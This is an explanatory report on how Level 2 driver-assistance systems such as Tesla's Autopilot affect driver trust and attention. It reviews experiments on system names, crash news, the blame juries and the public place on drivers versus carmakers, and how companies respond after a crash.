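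As well as quick reminders, the safeguard ratings consider whether a driver can steer a little without switching the system off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that Autopilot and Super Cruise stop lane centring when the driver steers, while ProPILOT Assist and Ford's BlueCruise keep it on. NHTSA had criticised Autopilot for switching off in this way.

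The pattern fits the 2021 survey, in which users of Autopilot and Super Cruise were far more willing to stop watching the road than users of ProPILOT Assist. Three systems are too few to prove that steering made the difference, particularly since Super Cruise also permits hands-free driving. But the explanation is plausible, because drivers who regularly help to steer have to watch the road, while drivers who switch the system off whenever they steer learn not to.

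A rating also can't predict how drivers will behave after months of practice. The test measures how soon the car reacts to someone who ignores the road completely, which the new Model 3 drivers rarely did by the fourth week. They looked away for shorter periods and responded just in time, and even a fast reminder may do little to prevent that.

### How trust can outgrow reliability

Trouble-free driving is evidence that a system is reliable, so drivers have good reason to trust it more as they gain experience. But dangerous errors are rare enough that one driver may never encounter one, so a driver can reason sensibly and still trust the system too much.

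Suppose a hypothetical system at first makes one dangerous error every 5,000 miles. After six months, an update halves the error rate, to one every 10,000 miles. A new owner drives 1,000 miles a month with the system on. She starts out cautious, guessing that it makes one error per 1,000 miles, and gives that guess the same weight as 1,000 miles of experience. Each month without an error adds another 1,000 miles to that experience.

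| | At the start | After 12 months without an error |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per dangerous error, in reality | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Miles per dangerous error, in her estimate | 1,000 | 13,000 |

The system has become twice as reliable, but her estimate of its reliability has grown 13-fold and is now too high. She reasoned correctly but was lucky, because the average driver would encounter 1.8 errors in those 12,000 miles. If errors occur at random, about 16.5% of drivers would see none in a year, or about 165,000 people in a fleet of a million cars.

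Inattention makes drivers more likely to notice no errors at all. Some errors have no consequences, as when a car drifts towards an empty lane and corrects itself, and a driver looking at a phone may never know about them. If drivers missed half of the errors this way, the average number they noticed would fall from 1.8 to 0.9, and the share who noticed none would rise to 41%. More drivers would then feel justified in looking away, and they would notice even fewer errors.

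Drivers who notice an error may not lose much trust in Autopilot. The owners in Dikmen's survey rated their incidents as only moderately risky, and some of Nordhoff's drivers felt safe because they had always managed to take over. But an error with consequences can reduce trust. One of Nordhoff's drivers admitted that he had trusted Autopilot too much until the car hit some debris and he realised that he was not a passenger.

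Even drivers who know the system might fail can become too bored to keep watching it. Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot's Limits* describes research on highly automated cockpits, in which pilots found automation harder to monitor the better it performed. Undark's *The Real Flaw in Tesla's Autopilot* recounts an early flight-simulation experiment in which people were more likely to notice a failure in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten.

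The observations of drivers are consistent with this account but do not prove every step of it. Dikmen and Burns asked owners about trust but did not watch them drive. The study of new Model 3 drivers recorded their behaviour, which could have changed because they trusted the car more, because they had learned the timing of the reminders, or both. Better information might correct too much trust, but a driver who games the reminders already knows what the car requires and needs a check that is harder to satisfy.

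### Cameras and a more capable FSD

Tesla has changed both the monitoring and the software since these drivers took part. The Model 3 drivers developed a habit of responding to each reminder and then looking away again. That should be harder now that the cabin camera tracks the driver's eyes, but drivers may still learn how long they can look away before getting a warning, just as they learned the timing of the old reminders.

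Improvements in FSD could reduce the benefit of the better monitoring. In 2022 drivers watched FSD Beta closely because it made mistakes all the time. As it makes fewer, they may start to treat it as they treated Autopilot, and on city streets they would have less time to recover from a lapse. InsideEVs' *Man Goes On Road Trip In Tesla* discusses a video of a driver napping with the system on, though one video can't show how common such lapses are. The article also notes that recent AAA work suggests drivers still have to step in regularly.

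Tesla could measure whether serious lapses in attention become more common with experience, since its cars already count shutdowns for inattention. It could compare the rate of shutdowns per 1,000 miles by software version and by how long each driver had used the system. Tesla would have to include the first, mild reminders as well, because shutdowns could fall even if drivers were looking away more. In the month-long study, severe alerts became rarer while drivers spent more time looking away.

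## What experiments show about names, crash news and blame

Experiments show fairly clearly that an ambitious name and description lead people to expect too much of a driver-assistance system. They also show that when a car and its supervising driver both make a mistake, people blame the driver more, although the difference was tiny in the most representative sample. There is much less evidence on how crash news affects trust, and hardly any on how a carmaker's response to that news affects it.

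### What random assignment adds

Owners might stop watching the road because of the name "Autopilot", or because they already disliked driving and chose a Tesla for that reason. The 2021 survey of owners could not distinguish between such explanations.

In an experiment, researchers randomly assign which name each person hears. The groups will then be alike on average in age, driving experience, opinion of Elon Musk and everything else, measured or not. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the name caused the difference. The 2021 Morning Consult poll, which measured trust before and after people read about Tesla's crashes, had no comparison group that read about something else.

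Random assignment has limits too. If researchers change the name and the instructions together, they learn the combined effect but not the effect of each. An effect measured after ten minutes may also fade or grow over a year of driving.

### Five names over the telephone

*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a 2018 telephone survey of a nationally representative sample of 2,005 American drivers. Interviewers asked them what they thought was safe to do while a Level 2 system was on. Each driver answered questions about two of five names, chosen at random: Autopilot, Super Cruise, ProPILOT Assist, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, and Traffic Jam Assist, a name used by Audi and Acura. The interviewers did not mention the brands or explain what the systems did.

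IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that, for every activity in the survey, the share of people who thought the activity was safe was highest for the name "Autopilot". While using Autopilot, 48% thought they could safely take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. The share was also much higher for Autopilot for texting, reading a book and talking on a mobile phone. For taking a nap, it was 6% for Autopilot and 3% for the others.

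About 800 people judged each name, so a gap of 15 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the names were a poor guide to the real systems. Super Cruise was the only one of the five that did not warn drivers who took their hands off the wheel, yet at most a third of people thought it would be safe to do that with Super Cruise.

Part of the effect may come from Tesla's fame. Many respondents had presumably heard of Autopilot and may have remembered a video of a Tesla steering itself, so the same name from an unknown company might have had a weaker effect. Respondents also gave first impressions, without the manual or on-screen warnings that a Tesla owner sees, and nobody observed them in a car.

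### AutonoDrive and DriveAssist

In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) recruited 90 drivers from the Washington, D.C. area who had never driven with a Level 2 system. All of them drove the same Cadillac with Super Cruise, but the researchers covered its logos and invented two names for the system. Half the drivers learned about "AutonoDrive" from materials that emphasised what it could do and how much effort it saved. The other half learned about "DriveAssist" from materials that emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both sets of materials were accurate and contained the same safety information.

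Within each half, the researchers also randomly assigned drivers to learn from a printed guide, a video or a demonstration on the road. The drivers then answered a questionnaire, drove about 31 miles on a motorway with a researcher beside them, and answered another questionnaire.

| Measure | AutonoDrive | DriveAssist |
|---|---|---|
| Hands away from the wheel, first two-minute sample | 81% of the time | 61% |
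| Hands away from the wheel, all four samples | 88% of the time | 77% |
| Feet away from the pedals, all four samples | 70% of the time | 54% |
| Knew after the drive that the system does not respond to cars at the side | 44% of drivers | 84% |
| Thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was | 42% of drivers | 11% |

Before the drive, the researchers described eight situations, including a deer walking towards the lane, and the AutonoDrive group was more confident in each that the system would avoid a collision. Super Cruise is not designed to avoid collisions and would probably have failed in most of these situations. The AutonoDrive drivers were also more willing to eat, talk on the phone or drive faster than usual with the system on.

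Yet 88 of the 90 drivers correctly answered that they had to watch the road and be ready to take over at all times. An ambitious description can therefore cause overconfidence even in people who know the rule. The driver in the Key Largo crash similarly accepted that he was responsible but expected the car to stop for an obstacle.

Where drivers put their hands and feet is weaker evidence of danger than what they believed about the system. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, so the AutonoDrive group was not misusing it by doing so. A better test of safety came near the end of the first half of the route, when the system reached the edge of its mapped area and handed back control without notice. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's (2020) summary of the study lists as a key finding that AutonoDrive drivers were more likely to take five seconds or more to respond. The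 figures in the full report are 23% for AutonoDrive and 6% for DriveAssist, but the researchers had planned to compare responses at a threshold of four seconds, and the difference at that threshold was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). The analysis included only 76 drivers, and the researcher sometimes told slow drivers to take the wheel, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

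The bigger limitation is that the two groups got different wording and emphasis as well as different names, and saw a demonstrator who behaved differently, so Singer and Jenness can't say how much the word "AutonoDrive" contributed. Teoh's survey does isolate the name, but it measures opinions rather than the behaviour measured in this experiment. Together, the two studies make it likely that names matter, but they don't provide an estimate of how many Tesla owners looked away from the road because of the word "Autopilot".

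This also makes it hard to predict what effect Tesla's new European name, "Assisted Driving", will have. The name resembles "DriveAssist", but the drivers in the "DriveAssist" group had just received a careful lesson on the system's limits.

### What a drive corrects

Experience reduced some of the differences between the two groups by moving the better-informed DriveAssist drivers towards the AutonoDrive group's overconfidence. Before the drive, the AutonoDrive group was more confident than the DriveAssist group in all eight collision situations, but afterwards it was more confident in only three. Singer and Jenness found no significant fall in the AutonoDrive group's confidence, while the DriveAssist drivers had become significantly more confident in five of the situations.

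The same thing happened with a question about a tight bend. Before the drive, 27% of DriveAssist drivers wrongly thought the system would slow down if its set speed was too high for the bend, and afterwards 62% did. Nothing on the route had given them a reason to think so, but they may have generalised from how well the system worked on an easy road.

Singer and Jenness describe an older experiment with a more encouraging result. In 2013 Beggiato and Krems gave 51 people one of three descriptions of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. One description was accurate, one left out possible problems, and one added problems that did not exist. After three drives in a simulator over six weeks, the groups' beliefs had moved closer to the truth. People whose description left out the problems lost trust with each drive and ended up trusting the system least. A company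 that oversells its system may therefore lose trust once customers discover its limits.

The results probably differ because the simulator trips showed people what cruise control could and couldn't do, whereas a smooth motorway drive tested few of their beliefs. A later study by Beggiato and colleagues fits this explanation. Fifteen drivers learned about adaptive cruise control and then drove the same real route ten times over two months. They tended to forget the limitations they had read about but never encountered.

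A system's name can therefore keep influencing drivers after they have used the system, if nothing they experience contradicts what the name suggests. Many Autopilot owners may never have had an experience that contradicted it. But nobody has followed randomly assigned groups for 10,000 miles, and half an hour in a Cadillac is too short to show whether the name still matters after that much driving.

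Accurate instructions help mainly with what they cover. IIHS also showed 80 volunteers videos of a Mercedes-Benz dashboard, after giving half of them a short lesson on its icons. The lesson helped people notice when lane centring had stopped working, but they often couldn't explain why. With or without the lesson, most struggled to understand the display when a vehicle ahead was still too far away for the system to detect.

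### What people read before they trust

Few experiments use anything like a real news report of a crash. Most give people general facts about automated driving, and some add a video. In *Anticipated emotions associated with trust in autonomous vehicles* (2022), for example, the text meant to lower trust lists accident rates of 9.1 per million miles for self-driving vehicles and 4.1 for human drivers. The text meant to raise trust attributes 94% of serious crashes to human error and describes the lives that automation might save. The texts differ in subject as well as tone, since one covers past crashes and the other covers possible benefits.

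Texts about the risks of automated driving can have a large immediate effect on readers' trust. In *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025), three groups, about 70 people in total, each received different information about those risks. The differences in information accounted for about 43% of the variation in trust just afterwards. That figure depends on how extreme the texts were and how soon the researchers asked, so it isn't an estimate of how much news reports affect the public's trust.

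The participants also judged how risky the car seemed when it drove with and without errors. The errors accounted for about 55% of the variation in perceived risk, while the earlier information had no significant effect. This suggests that direct evidence of how a car performs soon outweighs what people have read, though the comparison is imperfect because one result concerns trust and the other perceived risk.

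Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, found something similar with videos. They showed 42 students ten clips in which an automated car either always coped or always failed, then 20 mixed clips. The students' reported trust soon matched the car's recent performance, whichever clips they had seen first, but their decisions about whether to take over still reflected the first ten. First impressions may therefore affect what people do even after their reported trust has changed.

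Owners may therefore react to crash news differently from the public, because they have already made months of trips. But none of these experiments compared the two groups, and a student watching a 26-second clip doesn't face the danger that a driver does.

### Whether distrust spreads to other carmakers

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a Tesla crash damages trust in the whole industry. Researchers would have to show some people a report of the crash and others an unrelated story, then measure their trust in Tesla, other carmakers and driver assistance generally.

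The best evidence that distrust can spread from one company to others comes from 2015, when US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests. *Firms and Collective Reputation* treats the news as a natural experiment, since it affected some companies more than others. It estimates that the scandal reduced US sales of BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart by about 105,000 vehicles, worth $5.2 billion. Most of the loss came from damage to the reputation that German carmakers shared. Some buyers also turned away from diesel, while others switched from Volkswagen to the other German brands, which offset part of the loss.

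The study shows that one company's misconduct can hurt innocent competitors, but it can't be applied directly to Tesla because Volkswagen had deceived regulators, whereas a crash may look like an accident or a driver's mistake. It is also unclear which companies people would group with Tesla. They might become suspicious of all cars with automatic steering, or only of electric cars, or they might switch to another brand, such as Toyota.

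People seem to judge automated cars partly by brand. Researchers writing in The Conversation describe a study of 288 Americans in which the Tesla brand reduced the perceived risk of an automated car four times as much as the Ford brand did. That reputation could limit how much a crash hurts Tesla's image, or it could leave the company with more to lose.

### Blame when both make a mistake

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest set of experiments on blame. Participants read about a car with a main driver and a backup driver meant to correct the main driver's errors. Either could be a person or a machine. With Autopilot, the machine is the main driver and the human is the backup. In the key scenario, the main driver fails to steer around a pedestrian, the backup does nothing, and the pedestrian dies.

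Participants rated the human, and either the car or its maker, from 0 to 100. In the first three experiments they rated both blame and how much each had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings. The table shows how much higher the human's rating was than the car's or its maker's when a person and a machine had both made a mistake.

| Experiment | Participants | What they read | Extra blame for the human (points) |
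|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786, online | Short stories | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382, online | Short stories | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389, online | Stories in which someone dies whatever the car does | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375, online | Realistic newspaper articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US | Realistic newspaper articles | 2.6 |

In the first experiment in a preprint of *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), participants gave the driver of a car that works like Autopilot an average blame rating of 72.7, and the car or company 57.2. When the backup was a second machine instead of a person, the main machine's rating rose to about 68. The main machine made the same mistake in both stories, so having a human as the backup reduced the blame it received.

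People still blamed the machine when only it made a mistake. If a human was driving correctly and the machine wrongly took over and hit the pedestrian, they gave the machine or its maker 84 points and the human only 19. They also considered human and machine drivers about equally competent, so low expectations of the machine don't explain why they blamed it less when both failed.

The fifth experiment is the best guide to public opinion, and it found a gap of only 2.6 points, with ratings of roughly 66 for the car or maker and 69 for the human. Both ratings were high, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). Experiment 4 used the same kind of newspaper article and found a gap four times as large, so the earlier experiments, which used online volunteers, probably overstate the effect. The result of experiment 3 is also fragile, because the preprint used 586 participants instead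 of 389 and reported no difference between human and machine.

Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might go too easy on carmakers, and suggested that federal rules may be needed to compensate. A gap of 2.6 points is weak evidence for that prediction. Real juries, which hear far more than a one-page story, have reached mixed verdicts on Tesla. The ratings also can't be compared directly with the 67% and 33% in the Miami verdict, because participants could give both sides 90 points.

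### Blame for drivers who could not react

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022), Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues examined whether people blame a driver less when the driver has little chance of reacting. They gave each of 250 people one of five stories. In each, a car drives itself without trouble for a long time, then meets a situation it can't handle and asks the driver to take over immediately. The driver fails to, and the car crashes. Depending on the story, the driver had been fully attentive, using the car's entertainment system, or daydreaming about dinner or a holiday.

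Participants understood that distraction made the driver less able to prevent the crash, but they still gave a distracted driver about ten more points of blame than an attentive one. Whether the driver had chosen the distraction or had involuntarily started daydreaming made no significant difference. Participants gave the driver about 65 more points than the car and 56 more than the manufacturer.

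That is harsher on drivers than the NTSB was, since the NTSB also faulted Tesla's design. But the story favours the car by having it detect the problem and signal for help. At Williston and Delray Beach the cars never detected the trucks and gave no warning. Readers might blame the car more for a failure like that, which could be one reason the gap here was so much larger than in the experiments by Awad and colleagues.

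Researchers led by Peng Liu at Tianjin University varied whether the automation or the driver had caused a partly automated car to crash. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver*, participants blamed the automation and its manufacturer more when the automation was at fault than when the driver was, and thought the victim should get more compensation. A clear finding that the software caused a crash could therefore shift blame to the manufacturer, but the public often gets no such finding.

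### When nobody is supervising

The pattern changes when the machine is the only driver. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) ran two experiments, with 198 and 317 people, in which either a human or an automated car made the same mistake. Participants blamed the automated car more than the human. They also assigned less blame in complex situations, with an average in the second experiment of 47 out of 100, compared with about 73 in simple ones.

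The extra blame for the machine was small, and it doesn't appear in every study. In the second experiment by Awad and colleagues, a lone human driver and a fully automated car each got about 76 points for failing to avoid a pedestrian. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, the automated car got more blame and less trust than a human driver in five of six otherwise identical accidents, but the result reversed sharply in the sixth.

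Legal training does not seem to stop people from judging self-driving vehicles more harshly. Rachlinski's *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* reports that 967 trial judges assigned more liability to a self-driving vehicle than to a human-driven one for an accident in identical circumstances. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 people put little blame on the users of fully automated cars and a lot on the manufacturers and the government.

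Tesla can therefore expect harsher judgments for its driverless taxis than for customers' cars, even if the software makes the same error in both. In a Level 2 car, people place much of the blame on the human supervisor, but a driverless taxi has no supervisor. A name such as "Full Self-Driving" might lead readers to blame Tesla more and the driver less, if it makes them think of the car as driving alone. This is a guess, because none of these experiments varied the name and measured blame.

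### Apology, denial and data

No experiment appears to have given all participants the same account of an Autopilot crash and varied only Tesla's response. Research on driverless cars has examined related questions, such as how a company explains the cause of a crash or responds to a cyberattack, but no one seems to have tested the effects of blaming the driver or releasing crash data.

The closest evidence on apology and denial comes from an experiment about a chemical company, described in Fuoli's *Repairing public trust after a crisis*. Participants read two invented newspaper articles about a spill at the company's plant. The first made the company look incompetent, uncaring or dishonest. In the second, the company either apologised or denied the accusation. Participants then rated how much they trusted the company.

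Specialists in crisis communication have generally considered an apology the best way to restore a company's image, but Fuoli reports the opposite in the title of another work, *Denial outperforms apology*. A denial may work because readers who are unsure what happened give the company the benefit of the doubt, while an apology removes that doubt. Coombs and colleagues, however, call the effectiveness of denial a myth in the title of their 2016 paper.

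Timing could explain part of the disagreement. A denial is most likely to work before anyone can check it, but an investigator may contradict it years later. An experiment that ends a few minutes after the denial can't measure how much that contradiction hurts the company. A chemical spill also has no equivalent of the Tesla driver, whom the company can blame. The blame experiments suggest that many readers are already inclined to blame the driver.

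A useful experiment would give everyone the same crash report, followed by one of four replies from the company: an apology, a denial, a statement blaming the driver, or the full data from the car's last minute before the crash. Half of each group would later read an official finding that the design had contributed to the crash. Researchers would measure trust in the system, the company and its competitors after each step and again a month later. They would recruit both owners and people who have never used driver assistance.

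Such a study would not need to be very large. If trust scores on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, about 400 people per reply would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two replies. The study would then need 1,600 members of the public and 1,600 owners, and somewhat more to compare every pair of replies or to detect smaller effects of the official finding. Owners would be harder to recruit, but a misleading reply could be most dangerous for them.
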